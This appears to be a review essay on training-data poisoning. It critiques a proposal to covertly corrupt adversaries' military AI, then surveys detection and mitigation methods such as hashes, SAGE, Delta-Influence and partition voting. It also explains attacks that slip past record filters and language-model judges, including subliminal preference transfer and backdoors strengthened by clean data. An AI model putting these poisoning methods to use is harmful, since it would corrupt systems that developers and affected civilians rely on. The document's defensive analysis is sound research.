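In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI. One aim would be to make reconnaissance systems misidentify American vehicles. His proposal covers both adding records and changing labels. The operations would count as covert action under US law, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Strom had already urged the US military to invest in ways of deceiving enemy AI in *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), a Marine Corps student thesis.

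Conti argues that the surest way to gain access, though also the hardest and riskiest, would be to recruit an engineer who works on the adversary's system. Other ways include going through universities, contractors and data repositories. This fits the evidence that insiders can alter more records than outsiders can, and choose them better. In support, Conti cites the fact that more than 90% of the Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay there afterwards. But this figure weakens the claim, because it means that most of these students do not end up inside the laboratories that Conti wants to reach. An insider would also have to make changes that survive inspection. If the attack resembled the one on military vehicles, that would mean altering hundreds of pictures in a dataset of 1,456.

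Conti concedes that adversaries could retaliate with the same methods, and that the United States is especially exposed because its military and contractors rely on open, commercial and foreign datasets. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that using commercial AI models in military systems creates further routes of attack. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that the methods of Sandworm, a hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid, could be used against AI training data. Conti argues that the United States should prepare both attacks and defences, but does not show that the country would gain more than it lost from such an exchange.

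The second premise is that the effect need only be statistical. Conti rejects the claim that altered data would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it could make misidentification more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. This describes the experiments realistically but weakens the military case. Suppose the corruption makes a detector miss half of all vehicles. If each miss is independent, the detector will still spot at least one vehicle in a column of ten 99.9% of the time. A backdoor could make it miss all ten if they all carry the trigger and the trigger works in the field. The attacker could not safely check this beforehand, because the adversary may retrain the model, replace it or combine it with other sensors.

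Conti also expects errors to undermine the adversary's trust in its AI and push it back towards slower human decisions. The adversary would have to notice the errors first, and it might then find and repair their cause. Conti accepts that adversaries may instead keep using a degraded system if it still produces destructive results, but considers its poorer performance a gain anyway. Much of the harm would fall on the people the system misidentifies. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems used in Gaza, as a precedent for error-prone predictions that result in high civilian casualties. They do not say that anyone corrupted those systems, but the example gives reason to doubt that a military will stop using a system because it makes mistakes.

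Conti borrows three principles from the law of armed conflict as limits, while noting that they do not bind such operations in peacetime. Distinction would mean corrupting only systems with a military purpose. Proportionality would rule out operations likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and Conti suggests triggers that work only in clearly military situations. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

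These limits are hard to keep with training data because developers copy datasets and reuse models, so an altered picture of a truck could end up in a civilian system or an allied one. The errors may also spread to pictures without the trigger. In the test on military vehicles, the detectors labelled many unpatched pictures "military truck", and one of the other two classes was civilian cars. In a targeting system, mistaking a civilian car for a military truck could kill the people in it. The Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?* warns more generally that deceiving AI could make a hospital look like a target.

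It is also unclear who would be responsible. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes that whoever deceives an AI system should be legally responsible for the resulting harm if it was foreseeable. That test is difficult to apply to data corrupted years before a war. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* makes this gap in time its main legal concern, because ordinary sabotage usually has immediate, visible effects on a recognisable object such as a bridge. Conti treats civilian harm partly as a public relations problem, warning that an adversary could blame the United States for deaths caused by the adversary's own corrupted system. That accusation would be at least partly true if the corruption contributed to the deaths.

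### Known cases

None of these sources reports that anyone has corrupted a deployed surveillance model by altering its training records. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* makes much the same points as Conti, who proposes such operations but does not report any, although the article's headline suggests they are already under way. Police forces and armies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders would have little chance of discovering a successful attack.

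The attacks on surveillance systems that Kalbo and colleagues document came through cameras, recorders and networks rather than altered training data. In 2016, for example, the Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras and recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. In 2017, attackers disrupted the surveillance system in Washington, DC.

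## Finding altered records and limiting their effect

Comparing a dataset with a trustworthy earlier copy reveals every altered record, even if the edit is subtle. No other defence against modification attacks is as easy or as reliable, but it fails when nobody kept a copy or when the copy contains the same edit. Defenders then have to judge records by how they look or how they affect a model, or train the model in a way that limits the damage from undetected edits.

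### Comparing records with an earlier copy

The developer of the road-sign model could keep a list of hashes, like those that some image datasets now publish, which takes up much less space than a second copy of all 1,000 records. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash, but an attacker can easily do so with simpler checksums, which are designed to catch accidental damage. The developer computes a hash for each record after approving the dataset and again before every training run, and each hash that differs identifies a record that has changed.

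The hash has to cover the label as well as the photograph, or a label edit will go unnoticed. The list also has to be stored where people who can edit the dataset can't reach it, because otherwise an attacker could replace the hashes too. And the developer has to check the data that enter training, not just the original files.

A hash shows that a record has changed, but not whether the person who changed it had permission. Digital signatures help because the maintainer signs each new version of the dataset with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. A change log shows who changed which record, when, and what it contained before. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends signatures, secure storage and tracking of where data came from. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices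 for AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the same guidance, says developers should quarantine or discard files whose hashes no longer match.

These checks only confirm that a record hasn't changed since someone first hashed it. If a Wikipedia article contained a false sentence when the snapshot captured it, the snapshot's hash will still be valid. The same is true of an image that an attacker swapped before the dataset's compiler collected it.

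Records also change for innocent reasons. Websites resize and recompress pictures, so a strict hash check would reject many images in a list such as LAION-400M, although very few of the changes are likely to be attacks. Wikipedia's editors constantly correct and update articles, so a developer can compare two versions to find text worth checking but cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the new text is false.

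Finally, someone with permission to edit the data may make the malicious change. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* points out that standard security procedures do not cover insiders, or outsiders who pose as a trusted developer. An employee's malicious edit carries a valid signature, though the change log can identify the employee later. Requiring a second person to approve every change would at least force an insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

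### Looking for altered records without an original

*SAGE* needs no earlier copy, but it does need a few records that an expert has confirmed to be clean or altered. In the main tests, the researchers replaced 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with altered versions that kept their correct labels. The defender had 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two altered ones. A network trained on a different image collection converted every image into 256 features. The method then estimated the probability that image i was altered by comparing it with each verified image j:

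pᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images' features, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gⱼ is 1 for a verified altered image and 0 for a clean one. τ controls how much more the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both altered examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Its estimated probability of being altered is 0.57, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the method discards it. If its similarity to the altered examples were 0.8, the estimate would be 0.27 and the method would keep the image.

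The method found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 altered images against three kinds of targeted attack, including feature collision and gradient matching. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it never removed more than 2% of the dataset. The table compares it with three defences that use no verified examples, all tested against gradient matching with a pixel limit of 16.

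| Defence | Images removed | Altered images among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The accuracy figures look odd. Deep k-NN, which discards images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, removed less than half a percent of the data, which should not lower accuracy by nearly five percentage points. The defended networks may have trained differently from the undefended ones. If so, the removal of images may not explain all of the fall in attack success. Such a difference would not affect the counts of altered images found.

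Backdoors were harder to remove. The success rate of one clean-label backdoor fell from 91% to 13%, but another's fell only from 94% to 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, the method found only about half of the altered images.

The hardest requirement to meet in practice is obtaining two confirmed altered images. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of images altered in this way. If 1% of the dataset were altered, even an expert who recognised every altered image would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. The clean examples also have to cover all the classes, because choosing them without regard to class raised the number of clean images removed to between 1,500 and 2,200. The method also assumes that the altered images resemble one another. An attacker could make them more varied, perhaps weakening the attack, but the researchers did not test this.

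*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* proposes a statistical test that compares models instead of records. One model is trained on a version of the dataset known to be clean, and another on the suspect version. For any input, the test uses each model to list the labels that cannot be ruled out at a chosen threshold ε. If the clean model's list for a photograph contains only "stop" and the suspect model's list contains only "speed limit", the test raises an alarm because the lists share no label. The paper shows that for two independent clean datasets, the chance of the lists sharing no label is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05.

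The paper also proves that the test detects every "effective" attack, defined as one in which the suspect model's list contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's list excludes it. Detection follows almost directly from that definition, and weaker attacks can go undetected.

The test's measured error rates were low. When the researchers added a visible patch to 1% of CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels, the test missed 1.2–1.4% of patched inputs and raised false alarms on 1.6% of clean ones. It missed 9% and raised false alarms on 3% against gradient matching with ε at 0.15.

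These alarms concern inputs to the finished model, so they do not identify the altered training records. A defender who has the clean version could find every altered record by comparing hashes, or could train on the clean version instead. The test would be more useful for a dataset with thousands of legitimate updates, because comparing hashes would flag all of those too, but in these experiments the two versions differed only by the attack.

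### When no single record looks wrong

SAGE searches for altered records that resemble known ones, and AutoDetect searches for patches. Both would fail if the harmful records had no recognisable feature. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created a fine-tuning dataset of such records. They told one language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, or in which another model detected any favourable feeling towards it. The remaining answers look harmless, such as "59°" for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit.

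Models fine-tuned on these answers still often named the subject when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion. This resembles subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they are unrelated to it. Subliminal learning normally requires the two models to share a starting point, but Draganov and colleagues' attack worked between models from different companies.

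The researchers tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. Four filters based on word counts or a language model's judgment each flagged less than 6% of the harmful records, about the same share as they would flag in clean data. This was true even of a language model judge that knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the subject after training on the defended data. For comparison, the first column shows the result of removing a random tenth of the records.

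| Subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten | Classifier trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

In tests by Draganov and colleagues, no defence consistently stopped the attack, but some worked better than the paper's summary suggests. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, though it had the unrealistic advantage of training on samples of the attack itself. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the preference for Reagan by more than two thirds.

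The attack is very different from a small edit to an existing dataset. The requests came from a public collection called Alpaca, but a model wrote all the answers, so an attacker would have to replace every response, and anyone with the original collection would notice at once. In a further test, the strength of the effect depended on the share of harmful records, not their number, so a few altered records in a large dataset would probably do little. The result also concerns a vague preference rather than a false fact. In the attacks on facts that researchers have tested so far, the false fact has to appear somewhere in the text, where a reader who knows the subject can spot it.

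It does show that reading records one at a time can miss harm that only the whole collection causes. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything, but they did question the finished models. A language model judging the answers found something wrong in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for an unaffected model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

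### Tracing a wrong output back to its records

Once a model makes a suspicious mistake, a defender can look for the records that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training record supports a given output, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that ordinary influence scores often identify the wrong records. In a gradient-matching attack that altered 500 of CIFAR-10's images, scores computed with EK-FAC identified 87 of the altered images (17.4%) but flagged about 11,000 images in total, so only 0.8% of the flagged images were altered.

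Altered records support the wrong output, but many clean ones may too, such as ordinary pictures with the same label. When the effect is spread across 500 altered images, each may contribute less than some of the clean ones. Errors in estimating influence in deep networks probably make the ranking of records even less accurate.

Li and colleagues therefore measure how a record's influence changes when they alter the input that the model got wrong. Their method, Delta-Influence, works as follows:

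1. Take one input with a wrong output, and calculate how much each training record supports that output.
2. Change the input, for instance by blurring or rotating the picture, and pair it with a random label.
3. Calculate every record's influence again and subtract the first score from the second.
4. Repeat with several different changes, and flag the records whose influence falls sharply in nearly all of them.
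5. Remove the flagged records and retrain the model.

The changes break the link between the altered records and the wrong output, so the influence of those records drops sharply. The influence of clean records usually changes little or in no consistent direction. Using a random label contributes most to finding altered records, while changing the picture mainly reduces false alarms.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two image collections with three attacks: gradient matching and two backdoors that also changed labels. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of collection and attack. With ordinary EK-FAC scores, it was below 5% in three. Between 63% and 98% of the images the new method flagged were clean, so it still discarded many good records.

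It also worked without finding every altered record. In the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 97 of the 500 altered images, yet removing everything it flagged reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 altered images, the attack still worked every time. A minority of the altered images therefore seem to have been critical, even though the attacker had not chosen them for their influence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first removal also discarded about 2,800 clean images and the second discarded none.

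Searching from a known altered record worked less well than searching from a wrong output. On CIFAR-10, it found 8.4% of the altered images and left the attack fully effective, although the method succeeded on a second dataset. Li and colleagues explain that altered records act together on the target but may have little effect on one another.

This defence can begin only after someone notices a mistake. An attack on a single photograph may cause only one mistake, which may look like an ordinary error. Removing the flagged records may also have little effect, as was the case for most of the language-model behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied.

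### Voting among models trained on separate parts

A developer can also limit the effect of altered records without finding any of them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into parts, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each record belongs to only one part, so it can affect only one vote, however critical it is.

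Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 160 for "stop" and 90 for "speed limit". At worst, corrupting one part turns a vote for "stop" into a vote for "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. With m corrupted parts, "stop" still wins if

160 − m > 90 + m,

so m must be less than 35. With 34 corrupted parts the vote is 126 to 124, and with 35 it could be a tie.

The number of edits the guarantee covers depends on how records are assigned to parts. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using the sum of its pixel values. Editing an image can therefore move it to another part, so that one model loses the original and another gains the altered version. Because each edit can corrupt two parts, the guarantee covers 17 edits. It covers 34 if every record stays in its part. Label edits don't move records because they don't change the pixels. A developer could extend the 34-edit guarantee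 to content edits by assigning parts according to a permanent record number that an attacker cannot change.

This guarantee is deterministic, unlike the one Jia and colleagues derived for randomly chosen subsets. It holds however the attacker designs the edits, and it also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

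Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model sees so little of it. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images and classifies only 35.17% of test images correctly. Voting raises this to 55.65%, whereas a single network trained on all the images can exceed 90%. The last column of the table gives the number of edits for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer. For edits of any kind, it counts each edit as two changes.

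| Data and type of edit | Parts | Accuracy | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, any edit | 1,200 | 95.85% | 224 |
| CIFAR-10, any edit | 50 | 70.16% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, any edit | 250 | 55.65% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, label edits only | 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| German road signs, any edit | 50 | 89.20% | 10 |
| German road signs, label edits only | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

A vote of 160 to 90 is therefore better than a developer could expect for a typical CIFAR-10 image, where weak models spread their votes over many answers. The gradient-matching attacks on this dataset altered 500 images, far more than the guarantee covers. A vote might still defeat these attacks, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would.

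Levine and Feizi get much better results for label edits because they use a different method. If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn general features from all of them without labels, and then needs only the labels in its own part. This suits a developer who has hashes of the original photographs but doubts the annotators.

Rare cases remain a problem. If only three of the 1,000 road signs are half hidden by branches, at most three models train on one, and the vote may be wrong even without an attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each record to train several models, chosen in a fixed pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible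 guarantee, if the models learn from as few records as possible and an unproved conjecture is true.

### When clean data strengthens an attack

Mixing a suspicious batch of records with clean data can strengthen the batch's harmful effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. A batch that seems harmless when a model is trained on it alone may therefore still cause harm as part of a larger dataset.

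Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German, then asked it to continue 5,000 lists of numbers. Each request came from a user called Michael, and the answers contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these records, never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training on the original 5,000 records for as many steps as the larger mixture had no such effect, so the extra training does not explain the result.

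A test with handwritten digits is closer to an edit of existing records. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They then fine-tuned a small classifier on these images and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%.

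Clarke and colleagues think the clean records resolve an ambiguity. In the altered images, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier can attribute the label "7" to the shapes of those digits and largely ignore the patch. Clean images of the same digits rule out that explanation and leave the patch as the best predictor. In their simplified model of this process, the strength of the backdoor is

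L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q is the similarity between the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to blaming the task and the trigger respectively. With their illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with q at 1, 5,000 poisoned records give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. If the clean records are unrelated, q is 0 and adding them changes nothing.

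The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero, and so did removing the names from all the records. Clean data therefore does not help an attack that has no trigger, such as one that plants a false fact. The formula does not explain every result, though, since a large enough number of poisoned records sometimes worked without any clean data. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only small language models, with fine-tuning data they had constructed themselves.

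When someone edits a few records in an existing dataset, the untouched records are usually of the same kind and so provide a contrast with the altered ones. A developer who trains a model on the suspicious records alone removes that contrast and may wrongly conclude that the records are harmless. A safer test is to train one model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the suspicious records, then compare them on inputs that contain the possible trigger.
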